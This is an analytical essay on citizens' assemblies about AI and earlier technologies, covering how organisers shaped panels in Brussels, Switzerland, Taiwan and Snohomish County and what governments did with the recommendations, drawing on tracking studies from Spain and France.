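Members learn much of what they know about the subject from material and speakers that the organisers choose. Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart studied this in Brussels by attending every session of the virtual worlds panel and the Belgian AI panel, taking notes in the small groups, and talking to organisers and participants. They also sorted the recommendations by theme and the experts by the kind of organisation they came from. In the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking groups.

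Participants in the virtual worlds panel began by making collages from magazines to show good and bad European virtual worlds in 2050. These collages became the basis for their recommendations, although participants had learned little about the technology when they made them. They also wrote questions for a committee of experts, who answered them in a short slot on the last day of the first weekend, while an improvised theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. At the second session, the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about Renault's use of virtual worlds in its factories, without warning participants that it was promotional or presenting a critical view. On the second day of the final weekend, one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

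The Belgian organisers gave participants no briefing because they thought an opening lecture on AI would impose a frame, and they wanted the discussion to start from what citizens already thought and felt. Petit and Oleart argue that other things framed the discussion instead, including 15 demonstrations of AI applications and a list of suggested books and films. The list included books by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division, alongside *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*. A lecture does limit a discussion, but people who have never used AI will get their first idea of it from somewhere, and a sales demonstration is not obviously a better source than a lecture.

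More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel, most of them from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and digital rights groups were missing, although they were then arguing that the AI Act protected people too little. Petit and Oleart also saw a moderator interrupt a participant who was asking why a session on AI in defence kept returning to Ukraine and never mentioned Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. The expert later acknowledged the subject briefly.

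Petit and Oleart's most serious finding is that the organisers changed the line-up of speakers for the last weekend. The organisers told them that participants had been highly critical of AI in the early sessions and that the change was meant to "re-balance" this. According to Petit and Oleart, none of the earlier experts had attacked AI directly.

Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after the panel. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers attribute these changes to the transforming effect of citizen panels, but the choice of speakers might explain them just as well, and the two explanations can't be separated without a comparison group. Swiss participants also became more favourable to AI, so perhaps people worry less about a technology once they have spent several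 days on it.

The Swiss assembly also had a conflict of interest. The EPFL AI Center organised the event and paid part of the cost, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture. In one of their final proposals, the participants recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the institutions that should receive it. They may have wanted this anyway, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the survey before the assembly, and participants afterwards rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a lecturer from an institution with nothing to gain would have removed the doubt.

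In Taiwan, the largest reported change was in support for a proposal that platforms should disclose the algorithms they use on content and data. Support fell by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6% in one afternoon. The ministry does not explain the drop, but the reading material and the experts' answers are the obvious possible causes.

The Snohomish assembly heard from professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but from nobody who worked for the county. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to question the people they were writing rules for, and Nehring had suggested sending the IT department. Keeping officials out protects members from pressure, but it leaves nobody in the room who can explain how a rule would work.

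The facilitators in Snohomish also had participants act out imagined scenes, a technique close to design fiction. In one scene, someone called emergency services about a heart attack, and the automated operator failed to recognize the urgency.

A scene like this helps people imagine a failure, but whoever writes it also decides that the machine fails. The participants based their recommendations partly on these exercises. One of them, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that the clearest agreement she had seen was that nobody wanted to talk to a robot on the phone.

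### Drafting and voting

Small groups produce more ideas than a final report can hold, so someone has to merge some and discard others. In Switzerland, participants voted to keep two proposals for society and two for politicians on each issue, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording. In Taiwan, the ministry and its university partners produced the published summary. Tang adds that a language model combined ideas from 45 discussion groups into one package.

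The voting threshold also changes what an assembly appears to want. In Snohomish, a recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. Several dozen more got between 50% and 80%, and the final report lists them separately as having "broad support". A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. A simple majority rule would have made it an official recommendation on one of the most contested questions about AI. A high threshold gives a council more confidence that a proposal has wide support, but it favours proposals that few people object to.

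The Belgian participants voted on each of their nine messages and approved them almost unanimously. One man agreed with the content but abstained because he felt he had very little chance to take part in the debate.

Petit and Oleart conclude that both Brussels panels were "citizenwashing": the organisers used citizens to make existing policy look democratic while giving them little chance of changing it. The recommendations on virtual worlds fit this description quite well. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

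The Belgian messages fit that criticism less well, because a government seeking approval for its existing policy wouldn't have scripted them. Petit and Oleart describe them as preoccupied with investment and competitiveness, with little attention to social or environmental effects. Competitiveness does feature heavily, but the participants also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high risk, whereas they understood the new AI Act to treat them as low risk. They called monopolies in AI unsustainable, suggested exploring a robot tax and a universal basic income, and devoted one of the nine messages to AI's environmental footprint.

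A match between a panel's views and EU policy doesn't show that the organisers produced the match, because some participants probably wanted a more competitive Europe before they arrived. The interrupted question and the changed speakers are better evidence of steering, because Petit and Oleart observed the interruption and heard about the speaker changes from the organisers.

### The official reply

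At the closing event in May 2024, the Belgian prime minister thanked the panel and said its conclusions "can feed into the policies" of the EU. A vice-president of the European Commission praised a vision that could inspire all levels of government, and the coordinator of the Belgian presidency ended with "well done!". These replies, reported in the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, contain no commitment to reclassify deepfakes or to explain why not, and Pfeffer's method would give them almost no weight.

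The panel had little effect on public debate either. The organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and the participants wrote in their report that this surprised them.

The Commission did more with the virtual worlds panel. Three months after the last session, it published a policy paper that acknowledged the citizens' work. Petit and Oleart found that the paper mostly kept the recommendations separate from the policy itself, and used them on specific points or to support arguments the Commission was already making. This suggests the Commission considered the recommendations selectively. Showing any more influence would require comparing the final paper with an earlier draft.

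The Swiss organisers describe their 20 proposals as material for future debate. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but the organisers' report, published three months after the assembly, records no official response.

In Snohomish, the council had agreed in advance to receive the assembly's recommendations, and its members said they would consider turning them into law. Assembly members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. The figure of 35 is the number of recommendations the assembly passed, not the number the county adopted. New America's announcement for the November event, where Nehring and another councilmember were due to speak, mentions the assembly's approval but no decision by the county.

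Later researchers will find it easier to test the assembly's influence in Snohomish than in Belgium. Snohomish members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to keep final decisions in human hands, and to set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and employees, which would be a structural change if it were permanent. In two years, anyone can check whether the county has done these things, but linking them to the assembly would also require a record of what the county was planning before it met.

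### Taiwan's law against scam advertising

Taiwan's deliberation has the boldest claim to influence. In Tang's account, more than 85% of the participants were happy with a package of measures against fake advertisements, and the rest could live with it. "So, it became law," Tang says, adding that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. Elsewhere Tang names two laws that came out of the process: a digital signatures law, which Tang dates to May 2024, and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed that July.

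Tang's date for the signature law is slightly off, since the legislature passed it on 30 April. More seriously, the ministry's own report describes a different conversation. On 23 March 2024, participants discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users and raise standards. Scam advertising was not one of the four topics. The report also gives no result for a vote on a combined package. The figures near 85% come from separate survey questions, such as whether the government should fine platforms heavily for misusing AI. Such a vote may still have taken place, but it would be odd for a ministry keen to show public support to omit it.

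The law covers much more than the participants discussed. According to ECCT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024), a news item from the European chamber of commerce in Taipei, the cabinet's bill required large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, remove fraudulent advertisements, and verify and disclose who was paying for each advertisement. None of the survey results the ministry reports concerns verifying advertisers. The act also lets banks restrict suspicious accounts and makes telephone companies cut off some roaming services, according to the Liberty Times.

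One provision of the bill does match what participants wanted. It required advertisements to disclose when they contain a person's image made with deepfake technology, and 89.7% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content. But support for labels was already about 92% before the deliberation, so the government would have learned the same thing from an ordinary opinion poll.

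Much of the policy was also already being prepared before the deliberation. The Taipei Times (2024) reported on 8 March, two weeks before the event, that Tang was urging the legislature to quickly pass amendments to the Electronic Signature Act to make it harder to impersonate people. The Control Yuan's *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, an inquiry by Taiwan's government watchdog, describes two anti-fraud programmes and a set of five amended laws that preceded the 2024 package. The Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) presents the four anti-fraud laws passed on 12 and 16 July as drafted by officials to carry out the government's anti-fraud programme.

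Public anger could explain the speed. A Taipei Times article (2024) that July noted that the bills had passed in two months with little debate, and took this as a sign of how fed up people were with fraud. Officials later drew on Britain's Online Safety Act to decide which platforms were large enough for Taiwan's act to cover, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs explains in *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs claimed less for the assembly at the time than Tang does now. In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, it called the results an important reference for AI policy and promised a meeting in late April about how to evaluate AI systems. That meeting is the assembly's best-documented consequence. On 17 April, officials discussed the citizens' concerns with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of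 submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. In its longer report, the ministry says only that the results correspond to the anti-fraud bill, not that they influenced it.

Tang was in the cabinet and would know things outsiders don't, so this testimony has some weight, but Tang also promotes the method to other governments. The deliberation may have given ministers confidence or helped persuade legislators, much as the Brussels transport panel gave its drafters an argument to use with politicians. A draft of the bill written before 23 March, or a drafter's account of what changed afterwards, would show whether the deliberation did more than that. On present evidence, Taiwan probably would have passed an anti-fraud law in 2024 without the deliberation.

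The 94% fall, if correct, is evidence about the law, not the deliberation. It also doesn't mean that scammers gave up. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That figure counts the advertisements Meta caught and doesn't show how many scam advertisements people saw.

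### Present uses and advanced AI

The assemblies in Snohomish and Taiwan dealt with AI already in use, in county offices and on large platforms. The Belgian panel looked five years ahead and came closest to discussing advanced AI when it called for global agreements, comparing AI with nuclear weapons and landmines. Its members also worried that such agreements might slow Europe down and give other powers an advantage.

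The Swiss case is more surprising because none of the published proposals would limit how capable AI systems become, even though 63% of respondents to the survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Fewer said the same about job losses. In their opening message, the participants say that AI should not make decisions in people's place and that it may be developing too rapidly for politics to keep up, but they responded by asking politicians to move faster. The format may partly explain this, since participants had to address their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, who have little control over laboratories in California.

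None of the five groups had to decide how fast AI should advance or who should be allowed to build the most capable systems. A proposed global assembly on AI's pace is meant to fill that gap.

Ireland could have been a sixth case. In December 2025, its parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025). The committee repeated the call on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, urged a government that includes his own party to act, citing an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had not set up the assembly by then, and there is no sign that it has since.

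## Counts of what authorities did with recommendations

Citizens' assemblies on AI are too few and too recent to show how often governments act on what such groups recommend. Local planning and climate policy have longer records, because authorities there have had years to respond. Researchers have tracked what happened to more than a thousand citizens' proposals in these two fields.

### How a tracking study works

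Case studies of celebrated processes tend to make participation look more effective than it is, because processes that had no effect are rarely celebrated. A tracking study instead starts from a broad list of processes, samples the proposals they produced, and checks what happened to each. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) was the first large study of this kind at the local level.

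The researchers began with 809 exercises run by Spanish local and regional governments and kept the 403 that took place between 2007 and 2011 and had produced proposals. They drew 40 of these at random within groups, so that the sample covered small and large towns, three regions and several formats. One had left no records, leaving 39. The main formats were participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend part of the council's money), strategic plans, standing advisory councils and one-off consultations. Some exercises had produced more than a hundred proposals, so the researchers took at most 20 from any one exercise.

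In 2014 the researchers looked for the outcome of every sampled proposal in council documents, press reports and participants' blogs, and in 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. They classified each proposal as fully implemented, altered or partly implemented, or rejected. If a council formally accepted a proposal but then did nothing, they counted it as rejected. If citizens had wanted an activity on weekdays and the council held it only at weekends, they counted the proposal as altered. They dropped proposals on which two key informants seriously contradicted each other, which cut the total from 611 to 571.

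Counting shows how many proposals survived, but not which features helped them. Expensive proposals, for example, tended to be the ones with outside funding, so the cost worked against them while the funding worked for them. Font and colleagues separated such effects with a regression model, which has roughly this form:

log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u − cₖ

Y is the outcome, ranked from rejected through altered to fully implemented, and k is one of the two higher ranks. Each x is a feature, such as cost, and its b measures how much that feature matters. u stands for what proposals from the same exercise have in common, and cₖ sets how hard it is to reach rank k. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds of a better outcome by eᵇ. For officials' support, b was about 1.6, so support multiplied the odds by about five.

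### What happened to 571 Spanish proposals

Councils fully implemented 35% of the proposals, altered or partly implemented about 31%, and rejected about the same share. The outcome is missing for the rest. The table gives the model's predicted chances for different kinds of proposal, not raw shares. In each row, the remainder up to 100% is the chance that the council altered the proposal.

| Feature | Fully implemented | Rejected |
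|---|---|---|
| Full support from governing politicians and civil servants | 46% | 20% |
| Full support from only one of them, or neither | 17% | 50% |
| Fits existing practice | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing practice | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Came from a participatory budget | 51% | 19% |
| Came from another format | 30% | 36% |

Proposals had a 45% chance of full implementation if the exercise had facilitators, outside consultants and good information, and a 24% chance if it had none of these. This may be because good design produces proposals worth adopting, or because councils that pay for facilitators already intend to act on the results. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no measurable difference.

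Cherry-picking means that an authority carries out the proposals that suit it and drops the others. In 32 of the 39 exercises, the council fully implemented some proposals but not all of them. Councils were most likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, that officials liked and that did not change existing practice. Councils acted in some way on two thirds of the proposals, so Font and colleagues reject the common belief that authorities ignore participation. But they also conclude that the public mostly got its way when it asked for what the administration already preferred, and that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any participation.

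The pattern is convincing, but the term suggests more bad faith than the data can establish. A council that turns down an expensive idea with little benefit is doing its job. Some officials may also have come to support a proposal because the citizens persuaded them, which would make their support a result of participation. The researchers also collected much of their information years later, when people may remember having favoured whatever the council built.

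The overall success rate is probably too high. Font and colleagues point out that the worst-organised exercises leave few traces and so rarely entered their lists. They also note that much of the information came from council staff, who had reasons to present the results favourably. They tried to limit this bias by checking staff accounts against those of other informants. Nine further exercises dropped out because the people involved would not cooperate, and these may have achieved less. Above all, most of the proposals were modest, such as paving a stretch of road or creating a walking trail from a castle.

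### Twenty recommendations at Spanish rates

Suppose a hypothetical assembly gives a government 20 recommendations, 14 of which officials already favour. At the Spanish rates, the government would fully implement about 6.4 of those 14 (14 × 0.46) and about 1.0 of the other six (6 × 0.17), for a total of about 7.5. Ministers could truthfully announce that they had fully implemented more than a third of the recommendations, even though officials already favoured all but about one of the implemented measures. The assembly might still have hastened some of the measures officials already favoured, or given ministers the confidence to go ahead with them.

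This arithmetic shows that a respectable success rate can hide a small effect. The rates come from town councils in one country, dealing with projects that a council can usually carry out on its own, so they don't forecast what a national government would do with recommendations on AI. A national licensing scheme for AI developers would break with existing policy in most countries and be expensive to run, and the model implies that this combination greatly lowers the chance of full implementation. If a proposal that costs nothing and fits existing practice has a 50% chance, an otherwise identical proposal that is expensive and challenges existing practice has about a 9% chance.

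Applying even that figure to ministries assumes that they behave like local councils. A national government considering a recommendation on AI may worry that developers will move abroad or that a rival country will advance faster, concerns that a council planning a walking trail does not have. A national government also rarely has a single view for a recommendation to match, since one ministry may want a measure that another is trying to stop.

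### France and its rival tallies

National climate assemblies are a closer comparison for AI, because they make costly proposals that affect powerful industries. Pfeffer and eight co-authors followed 488 recommendations from six of these assemblies. They judged 328 (67%) more ambitious than existing government policy and only one less ambitious, the German assembly's rejection of carbon capture and storage. They then applied Pfeffer's test for influence to each recommendation, using 410 documents and evidence from 76 people with inside knowledge, out of more than 450 contacted.

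| Assembly | Who set it up | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | €4.5 million | 48 |
| Berlin, 2022 | City government, after a citizens' initiative | €450,000 | 2 |
| Austria, 2022 | Government, after a citizens' initiative | €2 million | 1 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | £520,000 | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | £1.4 million | 0 |
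| Germany, 2021 | Civil-society group | €1.9 million | 0 |

For another 62 recommendations, the evidence was too thin or contradictory to decide either way. An average across the six would mean little, because one country accounts for nearly all the successes. *Integrating citizen deliberation into climate governance* (Boswell, Dean and Smith, 2022) studied six national climate assemblies and found that their links to political institutions, public debate and civil society varied too much to expect a standard effect.

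President Emmanuel Macron announced the French convention in April 2019, after violent protests against a fuel tax. Over seven sessions, 150 citizens chosen by lot worked out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They handed over 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 "without filter".

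By that measure, the president accepted 98% of the proposals. Pfeffer and colleagues found that 33% changed a decision. Réseau Action Climat, a French network of climate groups, said in December 2020 that Macron had broken the promise and that the government was delaying or weakening many measures (*Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, 2020). These judgements can all be honest because they measure different things.

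Part of the disagreement is about what Macron had promised. According to the think tank Terra Nova's report *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), he committed to put the most fully developed proposals to a referendum or a parliamentary vote, or to enact them directly by regulation. A president could keep that promise by putting a proposal to parliament, even if parliament then rejected it. Many members expected the government to defend their proposals, so they regarded a weakened bill as a breach.

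The tallies also differ in how they treat altered proposals. The convention wanted to make ecocide, or severe destruction of the environment, a crime. The government chose a less serious category of offence, and members rated this response 2.7 out of 10 on average, Natura Sciences reported. Font and colleagues would probably have coded the proposal as altered. A government can count such a case as a success while a campaigner counts it as a failure, so a few dozen similar cases are enough to produce two very different totals.

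A third difficulty is deciding which government action counts as a response. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented. Campaigners thought these measures belonged in the 2021 budget bill but could not find them there. One would have encouraged compostable plant-based packaging. The government cited recycling funds and €80 million to help local councils handle organic waste, which is related spending but not the same policy.

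The date of a count also matters. In March 2021 the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) published a comparison of its proposals with the government's climate bill. It noted that the bill made environmental labels on products depend on an evaluation of trials but did not specify whether these were the trials already under way, so it was not yet clear whether the labels would appear. Parliament passed the law later that year, and any count made before then is based on a draft.

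Pfeffer's figure is the most useful of these for judging influence because it leaves out measures that were coming anyway. The clearest success concerned the loss of open land to building. The law that followed requires France to halve the rate of loss compared with the previous ten years and to reach net zero loss by 2050. Insiders said the recommendation had secured a win in a dispute between ministries that had long been lost, and had moved the debate forward by ten years. An ecology ministry official said the convention had helped win other arguments "that we probably would have lost against the Ministry of Economy".

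Most of the 48 added substance to a policy already in preparation or gave officials the momentum to finish it. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a political deadlock. None stopped a government plan or reversed the government's position. Many were also much weaker by the time they became policy. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the final rule set the limit at two and a half hours and covered only a few routes.

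One in three may be slightly too high, because the coders were readier to count a match as real knowing that the government had drafted a law from the convention's proposals, and because ecology officials had reason to speak well of the convention, which was their ally. But the contrast with the other five assemblies is far too large for this to explain. Pfeffer attributes it mainly to Macron, who gave the convention an unusually strong mandate and told the government to write a law based on its work. Lawyers helped members turn their ideas into usable legal text, and the press and campaigners then watched what the government did with it. This scrutiny probably increased the convention's influence, but it also publicised every instance of the government backing away from a proposal, so the French public came to see the most influential of the six assemblies as a failure.

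### When governments do their own counting

The Berlin government reported that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations. Pfeffer and co-authors found that two had changed a decision. Much of the gap comes from recommendations that repeated what the city was already doing or planning, which officials can easily present as the citizens' success. The assembly contributed to a revision of existing policy, alongside consultations with experts and interest groups, and had little room to add anything.

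Einhauser (2025), in *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, compared each recommendation of Scotland's climate assembly with the policies in force. Most went further than existing policy, and none changed a decision. An earlier evaluation by Andrews and colleagues had concluded that the recommendations largely followed existing policy, but Einhauser notes that it appears to have relied on the government's own response instead of making the comparison directly. A government can avoid rejecting a demanding proposal by describing it as existing policy, and an evaluator who accepts that description will underestimate how much the citizens asked for.

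Einhauser blames the lack of influence partly on poorly written recommendations but mostly on weak support from the body that commissioned the assembly. Parliament had initiated the assembly but the government had to run it, and Pfeffer reports that some people in government felt it had been imposed on them. Einhauser also worked on Pfeffer's study, so the two findings for Scotland are not independent. The assembly had 105 members, met over seven weekends and was well designed by the usual standards, but this evidently did not make up for the weak support.

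Pfeffer's team found that only three of roughly 340 recommendations outside France changed a decision. This is not comparable with the Spanish figure of 35%, because Font and colleagues measured congruence, meaning whether policy matched the recommendations, rather than influence. Of the reasons Pfeffer's team recorded for a lack of influence, about four in ten were that the recommendation added little to existing or planned policy. Many of those recommendations would count as successes in a study of congruence.

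The wider literature does little to settle how often recommendations have real influence. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy mini-publics for the London School of Economics and Dublin City University. They found little research on whether mini-publics made policy fairer or governments more accountable, or on how mini-publics affected people's thinking and the expertise available to governments. The number of articles does not show how many of the processes succeeded.

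The same report adds case studies from Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, based on interviews and an analysis of the recommendations. These also examine structural change, specifically whether mini-publics had become a regular part of climate governance. The report recommends strong links to political decision-makers, effective communication and a clear purpose. The advice about political links fits the French case well, but three countries chosen for variety can't show how often such links are enough. Averchenkova and Machani, in *Strengthening climate governance through democratic innovations*, still describe the effects on democratic governance as understudied.

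### What a count leaves out

A mini-public can change what a government has to talk about, which political scientists call agenda-setting, even if none of its proposals is adopted. Before the French convention, the government had to defend a climate tax against protesters, and afterwards it had to explain why it was not adopting much more disruptive measures. Pfeffer describes this as a remarkable shift in public debate, but a tally of the convention's 149 proposals leaves it out because it doesn't belong to any one of them.

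Omissions are just as hard to count. The French members left a carbon tax out of their report, although economists have long recommended one and the protests had begun over a fuel tax. A tracking study starts from the list of proposals, so it misses any measure that members avoided or that organisers steered them away from.

A count can be too low or too high depending on when it is made. Font and colleagues waited three to seven years and still suspect that they would find more of the strategic plans complete after ten. Pfeffer's team stopped counting between about one and three years after each assembly, when official activity had died down. They counted decisions without checking whether anyone carried them out, so France's target for 2050 already counts in full, and the figure of 48 would not change if a later parliament abandoned the target.

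The most serious weakness of a count is that it gives every proposal the same weight. France's rule on building land and its flight ban on a few routes each count as one success. An authority that wants a good score can adopt a dozen easy suggestions and reject the one difficult one. The Spanish results suggest that authorities choose in roughly this way even when nobody is counting.

If Snohomish County adopts 30 of its assembly's 35 recommendations on AI, a simple count will put uptake at 86%, whether or not the oversight board is among the five it rejects. Poole and Elstub (2025), in *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, offer a partial remedy. They follow each recommendation through the policy process and record whether officials accepted, rejected, ignored or reinterpreted it. They also grade how large a change each recommendation demands and how easily anyone could tell whether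 the government had met it (*Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics*, 2025). Researchers may disagree about what counts as a large change, but the grades would still make it harder to present a list of small concessions as a success.

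## Histories of decisions on earlier technologies

A decision history describes one decision, what the public said about it, and whether that changed the outcome. Most examples come from biotechnology. From the 1980s onwards, European governments had to decide which genetically modified (GM) organisms to fund, test and allow on sale, while companies pressed for approval and many citizens objected.

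### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark set up its Board of Technology in 1986 to advise parliament and encourage public debate. The Board developed the scenario workshop and the consensus conference, in which citizens assess a technology. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) describes the consensus conference procedure. Staff choose a subject that parliament is about to discuss, then advertise for volunteers or write to about 2,000 people. From the 100 to 200 who reply, they pick around 15 with no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. The panel spends two weekends reading and drafting questions, and the Board recruits experts to answer them. At a four-day public hearing in the parliament building, the panel questions the experts and then writes its report without them. Before the panel presents the report to the press, the experts may correct factual errors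 but not comment on anything else.

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament was debating the subject at the time, and a national research programme for 1987–1990 was about to start. Parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and voted to keep animals out of the programme, according to *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (Levidow, 2009).

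This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the recommendation was specific and the vote followed quickly. But in 1986 a "green" majority in parliament had already banned the release of GM organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. Members that cautious might have excluded animals without the recommendation.

The evidence that conferences influenced other Danish laws is weaker. Sclove credits conferences in the late 1980s with influencing limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, reports that parliament banned compulsory blood tests for job applicants in 1992 "partly due to" a conference. Both writers got some of their information from the Board, which organised the conferences. Heierbacher interviewed one of its project managers, and Sclove,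 who has campaigned for such methods in the United States, thanks a member of its staff for answering many questions. The Board remains the main source for these claims until someone checks the parliamentary record.

Besides running its panels, the Board joined the Danish Adult Education Association in supporting more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology between 1987 and 1990, often with environmental campaigners as speakers. Parliament's environment committee later questioned regulators about GM crops and the weedkillers farmers would use on them, often using questions that campaigners had supplied. Danish officials then asked the EU to assess the effects of these weedkillers too. Levidow regards this as indirect influence by the 1987 conference, but it could equally be the campaigners' influence, since they had started the debate before the conference and had their own public funding.

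### What members of parliament said

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) sent a postal survey to members of the Danish parliament, who were supposed to use the conferences' reports, and interviewed some of them in depth. He also used a representative opinion poll to find out how many citizens knew about the conferences.

Heierbacher gives figures from a European study of the same question, very probably this one. Three quarters of the members knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Of those who knew about them, 13% thought they sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament. That is about one in ten of all members, even though a discussion alone would have counted.

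Sclove gives a more positive account based on Joss's interviews, in which members were generally appreciative and several took conference reports down from their office shelves. The two accounts are compatible, because politicians can value a report as background reading without acting on it. The survey could also miss an effect that came through a few people, such as a specialist committee rewriting a bill because of a report that most members never open. The 13% figure is therefore consistent with the claim about the 1987 vote, but it makes that vote a poor guide to what usually happened.

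Although the conferences were meetings of 15 people, Sclove reports that surveys in 1995 found about 35% of Danes were familiar with them. Joss concluded that participation helps elected bodies assess technology but cannot replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

Heierbacher notes that reports often reached parliament at the wrong time, either years before it considered an issue or a few months after it had decided. Parliament's commitment to the Board, the field's best-known structural change, also proved temporary. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, records that the public Board was abolished in June 2012, after 26 years. The Board became a foundation that has to earn its income from projects. By then Danish politics had divided more firmly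 into left and right blocs, and politicians were asking for fewer independent assessments.

### A British funding call and an American asteroid

Outside Denmark, the best-documented claim of influence concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. In 2008 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had £15 million for medical uses of nanotechnology and could focus on only one or two. The council drew up six candidates with help from researchers, doctors and industry, and hired a consultancy to run public workshops on them.

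Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council and sat on the steering committee for the workshops, described the results in Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). Participants supported the research in general and thought too much caution could make the field stagnate. They ranked prevention and early diagnosis first and better-targeted drugs second. They were most doubtful about "theranostics", devices that would sit inside a patient, measure the body's chemistry and adjust the treatment automatically. People wanted technology that gave them more control over their health, and theranostics seemed to take it away. The council's call for proposals covered early diagnosis and targeted drugs but left out theranostics.

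Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that the council had declined to fund some research largely because of public objections. A week later Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to the same magazine to correct this. He said the council had closed no area of study and would still judge proposals on theranostics through its ordinary schemes. He also said the public's views had "contributed" to choosing the priorities for one call, along with advice from researchers and users.

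Blackwell's letter is stronger evidence than a minister's praise would be, because he had a reason to play the workshops down. He was trying to reassure scientists who feared that the public was choosing their research for them, yet he still credited the workshops with a part in the decision. Jones adds that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics and that the workshops gave the council "something to think about which was not obvious". The evidence doesn't include how the researchers, doctors and companies ranked the same six options. If they too had put diagnosis and targeted drugs at the top, the council might have made the same choice without the public.

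Jack Stilgoe of the think tank Demos, also quoted by Corbyn, proposed a harder test of whether the funded projects would look any different. The council promised to tell applicants and reviewers what had worried participants. When it awarded the grants in 2009, it had developed the programme "in close consultation with members of the public", according to an announcement carried by Nanowerk (2009). This repeats the claim about the call but does not show whether the funded projects were any different.

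Jones attributes the useful result to the concrete choice, because earlier discussions of nanotechnology had been so broad that they ended in generalities. The council could learn from the workshops which kind of medical nanotechnology people preferred, but the menu of options left participants little room to argue that the £15 million would do more good elsewhere.

NASA's decision on its asteroid mission resembles the British case, but the evidence is weaker. In November 2014 the agency supported two one-day citizen forums, in Phoenix and Boston, while it was choosing between capturing a whole small asteroid and lifting a boulder off a larger one. The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network, which Sclove had proposed in 2010, ran the forums. NASA chose the boulder in March 2015, saying that this option would test more of the technology needed for a journey to Mars.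 That reason would have been enough on its own. The forums may have added to it, but the people who argue that they mattered are mainly those who helped run them. The Trump administration cancelled the mission in 2017, before it flew.

### "GM Nation?" and the field trials

"GM Nation?", Britain's public debate on GM crops in the summer of 2003, was much larger than any consensus conference. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow crops engineered to survive weedkiller, including a maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Protesters were attacking test fields, and conservation agencies had warned that new patterns of spraying could harm farmland wildlife. The government paid for large field trials to measure any harm. It also sponsored the debate, on the advice of a commission it had set up in 2000, and promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

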